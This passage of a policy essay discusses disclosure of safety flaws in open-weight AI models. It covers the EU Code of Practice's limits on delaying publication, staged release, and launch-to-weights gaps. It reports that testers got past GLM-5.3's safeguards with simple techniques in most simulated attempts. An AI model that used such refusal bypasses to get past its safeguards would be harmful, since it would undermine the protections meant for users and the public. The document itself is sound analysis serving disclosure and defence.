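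If a base model's developer asks the finder of a flaw to tell nobody else, software practice gives the finder good grounds to refuse. OpenAI's *outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, allows the company to inform suitable third parties or the public without the vendor's consent. The case for telling others is even stronger with open weights, because a host can protect its customers whether or not the original developer cooperates.

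### The EU's 30-day limit

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires every signatory to publish a procedure for reporting flaws. The procedure must state that the signatory cannot delay or block publication of findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after learning of them. The Code allows a longer delay only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk.

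A developer could use the exception to argue for delaying publication indefinitely, on the grounds that a bypass nobody can patch will be as dangerous to publish in a year as it is today. But signatories have to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks before release. If a developer has told regulators that its model is acceptably safe without any refusals, it can hardly claim that another way around those refusals materially increases the risk. The exception makes more sense for a new method of improving the model's dangerous capabilities, which the earlier assessment may not have covered. It also seems to allow the evaluator to publish the result on time and hold back the method.

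The Code also bars signatories from retaliating, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or for publishing what they find. To qualify for this protection, evaluators must follow the signatory's reporting procedure and must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, use their access to endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. Publishing on a date agreed in advance does not count as a threat. Signatories also need an evaluator's permission before training on the prompts and answers from a test, which makes it easier to hold back some attack variants for a later re-test.

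It is less clear whether this protects someone who only downloads the weights. Under the Code, signatories can give evaluators access through public download, but they are also expected to publish criteria for selecting evaluators, so a researcher who never applied may not count as one. Technical retaliation, such as closing an account, would hardly affect someone with a private copy, but the threat of a lawsuit still could. The protection also applies only to developers that have signed the Code, so it does not help someone testing a DeepSeek or Moonshot model.

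### Finding flaws before the weights are out

Some developers now launch a model through their own services first and publish its weights later. Until the weights are published, the model is effectively closed, so coordinated disclosure can work. A tester can report a flaw privately, and the developer can fix it in every existing copy. The Code lists this kind of delay as an example of a safety measure.

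Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for staged release. Publishing weights is irreversible, and whether it is safe depends on the outside world's defences as well as on the model. Defenders need to work with capable models to build those defences, but everyone who gains access is also a possible attacker. Thinking Machines therefore proposes widening access in steps, through options such as a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and taking each step only when the evidence supports it. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe to publish once defences have improved.

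The company publishes open weights itself, so it has an interest in showing that a safe path exists. Its article also acknowledges that the path cannot be too slow, because defenders learn little that is useful from an outdated model. There is some evidence that early access for defenders works. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that their employer, Anthropic, first gave its closed model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the defenders had about four months before GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to the public, far longer than the recent gaps between an open-weight model's launch and the release of its weights.

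| Model | Launch | Weights published | Gap | Government test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days | 23 July, four days before the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | About two weeks later | About 14 days | 17 September, about three weeks after the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 days | UK AISI's cyber results in December, about a month after the weights |

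*Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms that Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights on the planned date. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot promised that model's weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face.

To be useful for repairs, a gap has to fit a test, a fix and a re-test. With *t* days for the first test, *f* for each fix, *r* for each re-test and *k* rounds of repair, it must last at least

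*t* + *k*(*f* + *r*)

UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary results on Kimi K3 seven days after launch. If a developer could then retrain the model in three days and re-test it in two, one round would take 12 days, the same as the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If retraining took two weeks and the re-test another week, one round would take 28 days and two rounds 49. A fuller first test takes longer. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after release, by which time all three gaps would have closed.

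The gaps are therefore long enough to find an obvious flaw, but probably too short to retrain the model and check the result properly. A developer can still postpone releasing the weights. This is harder once it has announced a date, as Moonshot did for both models, because customers and investors will notice a delay. It would be safer to announce the tests the model must pass and publish the weights once it passes them.

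Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. A month after the weights came out, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and nobody outside has published a comparison of the model before and after the delay. The safeguards may have improved during the delay, but they were still weak when the weights became public.

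Testing a hosted model can also miss the most important risks of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Testers can't fine-tune a model or remove its refusals through an ordinary hosted service, though the hosted fine-tuning that Thinking Machines proposes would let them try some of this. A filter on the service can also hide a jailbreak that still works on the weights, so testers should re-test the exact files that the developer plans to publish, without filters, and record the files' hash.

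Testers can save time by starting before the launch. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, early access to its open-weight model Inkling. It also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. Early tests don't lengthen the delay between a model's release and the publication of its flaws, so that time can be used for repairs and re-tests.

Developers get even more warning when someone reports a flaw in the previous version. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so flaws in the older models may well carry over. Someone who reported a flaw in Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out would have given Moonshot 88 days' warning before Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, and 100 days' warning before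 the new model's weights became public.

The EU's limit on delay is too long for these short gaps. If a signatory followed the same timetable as Kimi K3.1 Pro and learned of a flaw on launch day, it could publish the flawed weights on 4 November and still block publication of the flaw until 4 December. For a month, people would download a model that its developer knew was faulty. A better rule would end the developer's right to delay publication, at least of the result, on the day it publishes the weights. A developer that wanted to keep the flaw private for longer could hold back the weights until it had fixed them.
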